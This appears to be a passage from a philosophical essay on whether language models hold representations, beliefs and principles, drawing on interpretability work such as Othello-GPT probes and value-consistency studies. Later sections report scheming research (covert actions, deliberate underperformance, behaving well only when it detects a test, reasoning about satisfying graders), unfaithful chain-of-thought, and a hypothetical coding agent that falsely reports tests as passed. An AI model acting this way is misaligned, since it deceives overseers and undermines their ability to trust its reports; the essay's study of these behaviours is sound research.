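Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a GPT model's grasp of colour in 2022. They showed it 60 examples that paired colour names with codes, each made up of three numbers for the colour's red, green and blue components. The examples all came from one part of the spectrum, and the model had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent when the pairings were random. The model could have memorised the codes, since many web pages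 list them. So Patel and Pavlick rotated the full set of codes, which gave every colour a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. The model had probably never seen these pairings, and it scored 36 per cent. Memorised codes would not explain that result, though the score is too low to suggest a firm grasp of colour.

Yetman concludes that language models sometimes use representations. On his account, a state inside a system represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can use that information. Using it enables the system to deal with the feature robustly, so that small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt its behaviour. The state is also part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

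The first condition uses a standard measure called mutual information:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *Y*. Suppose the subject of a sentence is singular half the time and plural half the time, so the uncertainty about its number is 1 bit. If a state in the network matches the subject's number in 90 per cent of sentences, singular and plural alike, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the number. Any amount above zero satisfies the condition. Since almost everything correlates slightly with something else, the other three conditions have to rule out most of the states that aren't representations.

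Yetman denies that any behaviour could establish all four. In his example, Maha is driving home by her usual route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She arrives home with them. She may have used a map in her head, but she could also have tried every street in turn or followed a rule of thumb about right turns. If she had arrived without them, she might still have had a perfect map but been blocked by roadworks.

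That is true of one trip, but if she made 50 trips from different places, with different streets closed, and took nearly the shortest open route each time, trying every street would no longer be a serious explanation. Behaviour can therefore narrow the possibilities a good deal. Several kinds of internal organisation would still produce the same trips, but researchers can look inside a neural network.

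### A board inside the network

In work first released in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. The model, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

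At its best, the Othello model predicted legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, so the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move. When tested on games that included the missing quarter, this copy still scored 99.98 per cent, which it could not have done by memorising positions from its training data.

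The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small separate network that learns to predict some feature from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and the best were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from that. Probing an untrained network of the same design is a check against this, and those probes were wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

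Even a good probe might find information that the model never uses. So Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified a particular disc as the other colour. The model's next prediction generally changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This happened even for some boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so outputs alone could not have provided this evidence.

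The first probes had to be fairly complicated. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler ones worked if they classified the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white, which was how the original researchers had described the board. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector, a list of numbers, to the activations at each layer. They found that late in a game the model often computed its move before it had computed the board. By then nearly every empty square is a legal move, so the model can choose one without using the board.

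In 2024 a group of researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". The network seemed to use a very large number of local rules, which sometimes conflicted but together nearly always gave the right result, rather than one compact procedure for turning over discs. A human player who made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time would almost certainly be applying the one rule about trapped discs. The network's outputs fit that rule just as well, so an observer who attributed the rule to the network because of its outputs would probably have been wrong.

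Better tests of behaviour can sometimes reveal such a patchwork. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model that has learned the game should allow the same continuations after both. They applied this idea to models trained on Othello games and to models trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The taxi models nearly always proposed possible turns, but the map implied by their outputs contained streets that do not exist. A model trained on the shortest routes also did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

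### Words or the world

Othello-GPT's board is a simple case because the moves it trained on make up the whole game, whereas ordinary text is about things outside the text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the activations for colour words in several models resemble one another roughly as the colours do, although the models had never processed an image. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later recovered the approximate locations of cities and dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models.

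Structural correspondences are easy to find, as the six teaspoons showed. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be causally sensitive to the internal structure. The shades of a person's neurons might match the layout of her street, but nothing in her brain responds to those shades. The correspondence must also help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between some asteroids, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

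Some evidence of causal sensitivity comes from Jack Merullo and colleagues' study of how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the network adds a vector that changes its prospective answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added this vector as the model was about to output "China", the answer moved towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it moved towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this cannot be the whole mechanism.

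The network might still be exploiting a correspondence with words alone. "Warsaw" goes with "Poland" in text because Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so a structure that matches the text will also match the world. To decide which correspondence the network is exploiting, Williams asks what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is now a failure if the network's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write.

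Williams thinks a system's history determines its task, as Millikan did for her bees. A frog has the habit of snapping at small dark things because such things were usually food, so it fails when it catches a pellet. Pretraining strengthens whatever helps predict the next token, whether or not it is true. But when people rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, they can mark an answer down because it is false. Williams therefore holds that a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text, while one trained on such ratings can acquire the task of getting things right.

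Raters, however, can reward only what they believe is correct. In the week after the secret move to Kraków, they would still reward "Warsaw". The model's task might therefore seem to be to say what raters believe, and the gambler example showed that being taken as correct differs from being correct. Williams could reply that no selection process is perfect, and that frogs also acquired their habit partly by eating things other than flies. This reply works where raters are mostly right for good reasons, as they are about capitals, but it is much weaker for questions on which they know no more than the model.

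Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that people's ratings can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. They add that pretraining alone can do this in limited domains, where predicting text well depends on getting something outside language right. On their view, images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's outputs to be about the world. A camera would give a model new regularities between situations and statements, but the word "green" would be about leaves only if training had selected the states behind it for tracking such things.

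Williams proposes an experiment to settle particular cases. The most common pairings in text sometimes differ from the facts. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common pairings more closely, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Performance would be measured by how well the model predicts text if it has only been pretrained, and by how often it answers correctly if it has also been trained on human ratings.

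Yida Chen and colleagues came closest to doing this in 2023, when they used a probe to find directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activations away from a city's true position made the models noticeably worse at naming its country. But both models had only been pretrained, so on Williams's account the researchers should have measured how well they predicted text instead of how often they were right. They also didn't compare the effect with that of a rival adjustment based on patterns in the text.

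### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but that beliefs also require dispositions to act. On the account they take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. Beliefs and desires therefore have to be worked out together.

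They think a text-only model still has opportunities to act. A person who could communicate only by typing might still bargain, give orders and play chess. Newer systems also use code editors, browsers and files to carry out long tasks. A coding agent may split a job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to describe the agent as wanting the program to work and believing that a certain line is at fault.

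Goldstein and Levinstein see reasons to hesitate, since the user supplies the agent's goal and a new session may start with no memory of the last one. Neither reason seems decisive, because employees also get many of their goals from other people, and Millière and Buckner mention systems with added memory. A more serious problem is that a slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to attribute a settled view to the model.

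One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This would preserve the attribution within a conversation, but an observer could then learn nothing about one conversation from another, and she would still have to explain why rewording a question mid-conversation changed the answer. The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different users because it is lying. This is possible, but without independent signs of lying it is the same kind of excuse as the landlord's. The observer would need to show, for instance, that the answers match what each user seems to want to hear while something inside the model stays the same.

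### Logging what a model takes to be so

In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers systematically try to find AI systems' attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting a door to be open. His long-term aim is thought logging, which means keeping a running record of all the important attitudes of this kind in a system. He allows for attitudes that resemble belief and desire without having every feature of the human versions, so researchers need not first agree on whether models have minds.

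Much of what researchers can find inside language models does not amount to a proposition. Anthropic's researchers identified an activation pattern in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. The pattern evidently concerned the bridge, but it did not show what, if anything, the model took to be true of it.

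Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that used a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, with accuracies from about 72 to 97 per cent. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes to below chance. The probes had apparently learned some feature that usually went with truth in the training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a state should be mostly accurate, fit logically with other such states, work the same way across subjects and affect the model's output before researchers call it belief-like.

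Where researchers do find a good candidate, they can learn things about errors that outputs don't reveal. Suppose a model follows "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented the subject correctly and made the error later. Millière and Buckner suggest using a probe to test whether the activations encode a singular or a plural subject. If the probe indicates a plural, and changing only that part of the activations makes the model output "is", that is good evidence that the error began with how the model represented the subject. An observer can often ask a person which mistake he made, but he may not know, as the shoppers with the stockings showed.

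Internal evidence has also begun to show whether models plan ahead. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced its outputs. When it wrote rhyming verse, patterns for possible rhyme words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The coming rhyme was already affecting the words before it, though this doesn't prove that the model intended to rhyme.

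In 2026 Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported on activation oracles, language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these oracles can detect some undesirable tendencies that further training has introduced. An oracle comes closer to Chalmers's log than a probe for a single feature does, because a researcher can ask it about anything. But its answer is itself the output of a language model, so the researcher has to check it by changing the activations and seeing what happens.

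Even a perfect log would have the same limitation as the tortoise's list. It might record that a model accepts "there is lightning" and then "there will be thunder", without showing whether the model inferred one from the other. To find out, researchers would have to remove the first and see whether the second disappeared. If it did, the model's conclusion depended on its premise. Researchers would still not know whether the model took the step to be correct, because an entrenched association would produce the same result.

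## Whether language models act on the principles they state

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can take a step to be correct, or can only match patterns left by people who did. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, approach the dispute through the philosopher Paul Horwich's account of meaning. Horwich holds that a word means what it does because people regularly accept certain sentences containing it in certain circumstances. He treats this regularity as an ideal law that, like the gas laws, holds other things being equal. Speakers follow it implicitly, without being able to state it or knowing that they do so.

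By that standard a chatbot seems to follow rules, since training has made it use most words the way people do. But the Earth's orbit also conforms to a law, and nobody thinks the Earth is following a rule. Horwich therefore considered a further condition, that speakers correct themselves when they depart from the law, though he doubted that rule-following requires this. Janović and Babič think language models barely meet the condition, because a model revises an output only when a user prompts it to. They suggest that training gives the model a kind of immunity to breaking the rules, whereas a child also learns to react when somebody breaks them.

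Their claim about revision does not hold for models trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model they had rewarded for correct answers had begun to recheck its own steps. Such a model may write that 19 + 19 is 28, then, unprompted, write that it forgot to carry and change the answer to 38. This could still be just a habit of second-guessing, like that of the pupil who changed right answers as readily as wrong ones.

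Better self-correction would not satisfy everyone. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends the article named in his title, which uses Brandom's theory to argue that models conform to rules without following them. On this view, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to defending it or withdrawing it if challenged. A model's outputs fit the pattern of such exchanges, including the withdrawals, but Sambrotta thinks the only norms it has mastered concern which words follow which. He denies that a chatbot asserts things on somebody's behalf, as a press officer does for a minister, because there is usually nobody for it to speak for. He also rejects the idea, explored by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, that it makes primitive assertions like a small child's. He prefers to say that users play a game of make-believe in which the outputs count as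 assertions.

An American court case seems to support Sambrotta. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how a court penalised the lawyer Steven Schwartz, a colleague and their firm after Schwartz filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The court did not penalise ChatGPT, which had nothing to lose. But it did hold the firm to account, even though a law firm has no mind apart from the people in it. If commitments depend on how a community treats its members, people could one day treat a model as committed too. Sambrotta would reply that the model must also be responsive to norms of inference, and that a system trained on word statistics is not. This reply is weaker, because it infers what a network can do from how developers trained it.

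Some supporters of the opposing side start from the same theory of meaning. Sambrotta mentions Ryan Simonelli, who proposes that a system could have conceptual understanding without being sentient. Janović and Babič have doubts, but they end by wondering whether the patterns of use that models reproduce might simply be what gives words their meaning. They say that anyone who denies this should specify what a system would have to do before we credited it with understanding.

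An observer doesn't need to settle whether a model is the sort of thing that could follow principles. She can first find out whether the principles it states affect its other behaviour. If they don't, the dispute hardly matters.

### What models state and what they choose

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 pairs of questions for *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. One question in a pair might ask whether adults should teach children to compete or to co-operate, while the other describes a summer camp counsellor who can organise either an obstacle race or a group challenge. GPT-4-Turbo, the most consistent of the 12 models, gave matching answers to 76 per cent of the pairs. Two small Llama 2 models scored about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

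A mismatch between a model's stated opinion and its choice is not always a breach of principle. One item asks whether all children should have to complete their education before they start work, then presents a choice facing a school careers counsellor. A model that agrees with the opinion counts as inconsistent if it steers a struggling pupil towards alternative courses that can lead to an early job, though many counsellors who hold the same opinion would do so too. Matches can also mislead. GPT-4-Turbo's answers matched 84 per cent of the time on ethical questions, but a model that always picked the more decent-sounding option would match even if its two answers were unconnected.

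Xu and her colleagues also tested for such a link directly. They trained several smaller models to reverse their stated opinions, then checked their choices in the matching situations. They trained other copies to reverse their choices, then checked their opinions. If one principle lay behind both answers, a change in one should have carried over to the other. The untrained answers changed much less, and many of those changes went in the wrong direction. However, training a model on a multiple-choice question may teach it little more than a new answer to that question. One model's consistency reached 86 per cent when the researchers added newly generated, matching examples to its training, compared with 71 per cent when they only repeated the original questions.

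Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The study's main measure of agreement between statements and choices was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.564 and the worst 0.179. Yet the models' choices contradicted their statements in only 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 pairs of value and setting.

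These results are compatible because the models agreed with most of the values, and the score ignores every pair in which a model agreed both times. If *D* is the number of pairs in which it disagreed both times, and *M* the number of mismatches, then

F1 = 2*D* / (2*D* + *M*).

Suppose a model agrees both times in 80 of 100 pairs, disagrees both times in 5 and contradicts itself in 15. It is consistent in 85 per cent of pairs, but its score is 10/25, or 0.4. Some of the contradictions are also debatable. In one, a model rejected social power in the context of work in India, then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. Many managers do these things without caring much about power.

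Any gap between what models say they value and what they choose also needs to be compared with the same gap in people. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a questionnaire about ten basic values, then dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts in which each of the four options expressed a different value. The correlation between professed and chosen values was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only ten values to compare, the difference between these figures means little. Low correlations are unsurprising, since someone who values both security and independence has to choose between them when they conflict, and giving one up doesn't show that he never valued it.

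Huang's team also asked the same questions in several wordings. The models' answers to the questionnaire varied more with the wording than their answers to the dilemmas did. Xu's team found something similar. These results suggest that a model's general statements about its values can be less stable than its choices in particular cases.

All three studies are limited because the "actions" they measured were further answers to multiple-choice questions. A model that selects "I would return the wallet" has only made another statement. In Sellars's terms, the researchers compared statements with other statements and did not test the regularities that lead from statements to changes in the world. Most of the models they tested are also well behind current ones, and some evidence suggests that consistency has improved.

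Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 500 cases to each of nine models in each of three areas. One area was whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking how probable something was and others asking for a decision. The researchers then tried to predict a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and the reverse, using a single number *z* for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision is

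log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*.

They estimate α and β from the model's answers. If β is 2 and the model acts half the time when *z* is 0.2, it will act about 75 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3 and about 17 per cent when *z* is 0.1. For the most capable models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weaker models were much harder to predict.

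This is evidence about beliefs, but some of the prompts also gave a rule for acting. One told the model to act if the probability was above 20 per cent. Another offered a bet that won four points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. Anyone who wants the most points on average should take that bet in the same cases, because 4*p* − (1 − *p*) is positive exactly when *p* is above 0.2. The weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. The strongest came close to the stated rule whatever the wording. But the prompt supplied the rule, and the models lost nothing by following it. Models might be less likely to follow a principle they have only from training, especially when a user is pressing for something else.

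### Whether the stated reason was the reason

Many models write out their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning shows which principle a model acts on, researchers plant hints in their questions. In the experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added remark that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the remark has presumably swayed it, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning acknowledges this. Anthropic published a well-known study of this kind in 2025.

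*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models by giving them hints. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, it rated the reasoning as faithful about the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures depend a good deal on the scoring method. A second method raised the average to 82.6 per cent and reversed the order of two related models. The larger model scored 81.0 per cent and the smaller 56.9 by one method, compared with 71.9 and 80.2 by the other.

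*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's remark might, for instance, lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. If that argument settles the answer, a model that states the argument but omits the remark has given the reason it acted on, though not what led it to that reason. This defence fails if the model would have rejected the argument without the hint. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same argument without the professor's remark.

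A model may also state that one ought to go by evidence and not by authority, then take the professor's answer and justify it with a paragraph about evidence. It is then much like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by the weave. Both may have espoused the principle they cited, but it didn't produce the choice. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, instead have models say in advance how they would behave if somebody changed the input, which makes the claim harder to tailor to the result.

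### Behaving well because it is a test

A model that acts on its stated principle in an experiment may be following a different principle about how to behave in experiments. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, met this problem in a study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The study concerns covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written principles against covert actions, then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

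The share of samples in which o3's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3 per cent before the training to 4.5 per cent after. For o4-mini the share rose from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent. In one evaluation, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself underperforming on purpose, and it sometimes graded honestly only because it had worked out that it was being tested. Such a grade is consistent with both the principle that one ought to grade honestly and the narrower principle that one ought to grade honestly in tests.

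Apollo Research found by experiment that reasoning about being tested reduced o3's covert actions, so awareness of testing could explain part of the improvement. Even if all of the 4.5 per cent of samples in which o3 stated this awareness would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. The rest could be a real change, or o3 could have recognised some tests without writing so, and an observer who reads only the reasoning can't tell which. Awareness also doesn't always improve behaviour, since the models sometimes guessed that they were in a test and took the covert action anyway.

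The problem is likely to grow. During a separate OpenAI training run meant only to improve capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. Capability training also partly undid the earlier work on o4-mini, raising its rate of covert actions from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, the researchers' post about the study, reports that on one set of questions, none of 600 samples showed deliberate underperformance before the capability training, and 14 did afterwards. None of the 14 cited the written principles, and many contained reasoning about how the grading worked and how to satisfy it.

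"Do what the grader rewards" is therefore a serious alternative to nearly any trained principle as an explanation of a model's conduct. Graders mostly reward honesty, so an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same in most tests. They behave differently when a false report would earn a better grade, or when the model has strong evidence that nobody is grading. In July 2026 Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning used on production models makes them seek reward more.

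### Whose principle it would be

If a model espouses a principle, it isn't obvious what holds the principle. It could be the trained network, which may be running thousands of conversations at once. It could also be the assistant character that developers train the network to produce, or something that lasts only as long as one conversation.

The bare network is the least promising candidate for something that acts on the principles it states. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that even asking it who first walked on the Moon is only asking which words are likely to come next. A network that will continue a swindler's letter as readily as an auditor's report doesn't hold the principles of either writer, though it has to model both.

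*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pretraining teaches a network many characters, and later training selects and refines one, the Assistant, with its own goals, beliefs and values. Principles would then belong to the Assistant, much as Hamlet's scruples belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. If so, a network given a new character should act differently as well as speak differently, as an actor does in a new part. But *The Personality Illusion* found that assigning a model a persona changed how it described itself as intended, and had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour. A character that a user sets up in a sentence or two seems to change mostly what the model says. The Assistant may have more effect on what the model does, because developers spend far longer on it.

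Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much of a model's opinion is specific to a single conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so a model can form an opinion that is specific to one conversation. Still, answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another, as one would expect if the opinions also depended partly on the network itself.

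Sellars's axiom covers groups as well as persons, which affects how to interpret the records of a model's behaviour. One hundred trials in separate conversations may be more like a survey of 100 villagers than 100 observations of one villager. If 60 villagers bow to the king and 40 don't, each villager may still act consistently.

### Reporting a test that never ran

Suppose a company uses an AI agent that writes programs, runs tests on them and reports to a programmer. An observer wants to know whether the agent espouses the principle that one ought not to report a test one did not run. She runs three sets of 100 trials. In the first, she asks whether a programmer may report such a test, and the agent answers no 98 times. In the second, she shows it another agent's log and a report of a test missing from the log, and it objects 95 times. In the third, she gives it jobs in which the testing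 software crashes before the test can start. The agent says in 40 of its reports that the test passed, and in the other 60 it doesn't claim to have run the test.

The 95 objections are evidence only if the agent can tell bad reports from good ones. To test this, the observer should also show it 100 honest reports. If it objects to 90 of those, it objects to most reports whether or not they are honest, but if it objects to only 4, it can recognise a breach. The observer should also check whether the 60 reports mention tests. If most don't, the agent may simply write short reports, and so conform to the rule much as the tourist did on the escalator.

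If the agent passes both checks, the observer can rule out that it failed to understand the principle, and she can't explain 40 false reports in 100 as occasional slips. Several other explanations remain. The agent may have learned to condemn false reports in discussion while its own reports copy the usual form, which ends with "all tests passed". It may espouse the principle but, on long jobs, lose track of which tests it has run. Or it may act on a different principle, that one ought to give the reader the report she wants. That would also explain why it condemns false reports when asked, since readers like to hear them condemned.

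More trials of the same three kinds would hardly help her choose between these readings. She needs trials for which the readings predict different results. So far she has looked at what the agent states, how it judges others and what it does. She also needs to test how it treats its own breaches. The table shows what she would expect under each reading.

| Reading | If she rewords the job or the report form | If honesty becomes costly | If the agent can correct its report |
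|---|---|---|---|
| It copies the usual form of a report | Honesty changes a lot with the form | Little change while the form stays the same | Few corrections unless somebody asks |
| It espouses the principle but loses track | Little change, with most failures on long jobs | Little change | It withdraws false claims and keeps true ones |
| It gives readers what they want | Little change while the reader's wishes stay clear | Honesty drops sharply | It withdraws false claims mainly when the reader would welcome it |

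A researcher can first test the wording of the report form in 100 new trials, using a form with a box marked "not run" in 50 and a form with only a single line for results in the other 50. If the agent reports honestly 45 times with the box and 15 times without it, the total is still 60, but the form explains most of the difference. Someone who cared about the principle would write "not run" on the single line.

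To vary what the agent stands to lose by reporting honestly, the observer can tell it in 50 trials that a missing test doesn't matter, and in another 50 that the job will count as a failure unless the tests pass. Honest reports might then fall from 48 to 12, which would be hard to explain if the agent were merely losing track. She should also include trials in which a lie could bring no benefit. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes a game in which a model sends another player a message about its move. In one version, the other player has already moved when the model sends the message, so misleading them can't help. Similarly, the observer could ask for a report after the programmer has accepted the job for good. If the false reports stop, the agent had been making them for the benefit they would bring it.

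An agent may accept a principle even if it follows it much less often when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. People give in to temptation over things they think wrong, like the son who watches football instead of ringing his mother. The agent's later behaviour can help distinguish temptation from indifference. Once the job is over, the observer gives the agent its log again and, without mentioning the test, asks it to write a handover note for the next programmer. She does this after 40 false reports and 40 true ones. If the agent corrects 34 of the false reports and withdraws only one of the true ones, it is treating its own false reports as mistakes when it has little to gain by doing so. If it corrects only 3 of the false reports, the principle seems to affect only what it says in discussion. If it withdraws 34 of each, it has learned to withdraw reports when shown a log, whether or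 not they are true.

The trials won't work if the agent recognises them as tests. The observer could build them from the company's real jobs, with real logs and ordinary crashes, and compare the results with what the agent does in daily use. She could also exclude every trial in which the agent mentions a test in its reasoning, though this would miss cases where it recognised the test but didn't write that down.

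Finally, she can find out whether the 60 honest reports came from an agent that is consistent within each conversation or one that is not. She runs 100 new conversations with five crashed tests in each. If the agent is honest all five times in about 60 conversations and never in the rest, it is consistent within each conversation but differs between them. If it is honest about three times in nearly every conversation, it is inconsistent within each one. After one false report, though, the agent may give more just because the conversation already contains one. To check for this, she can write the first report herself, honest in half the conversations and false in the other half, and see whether the agent's remaining four reports follow it.
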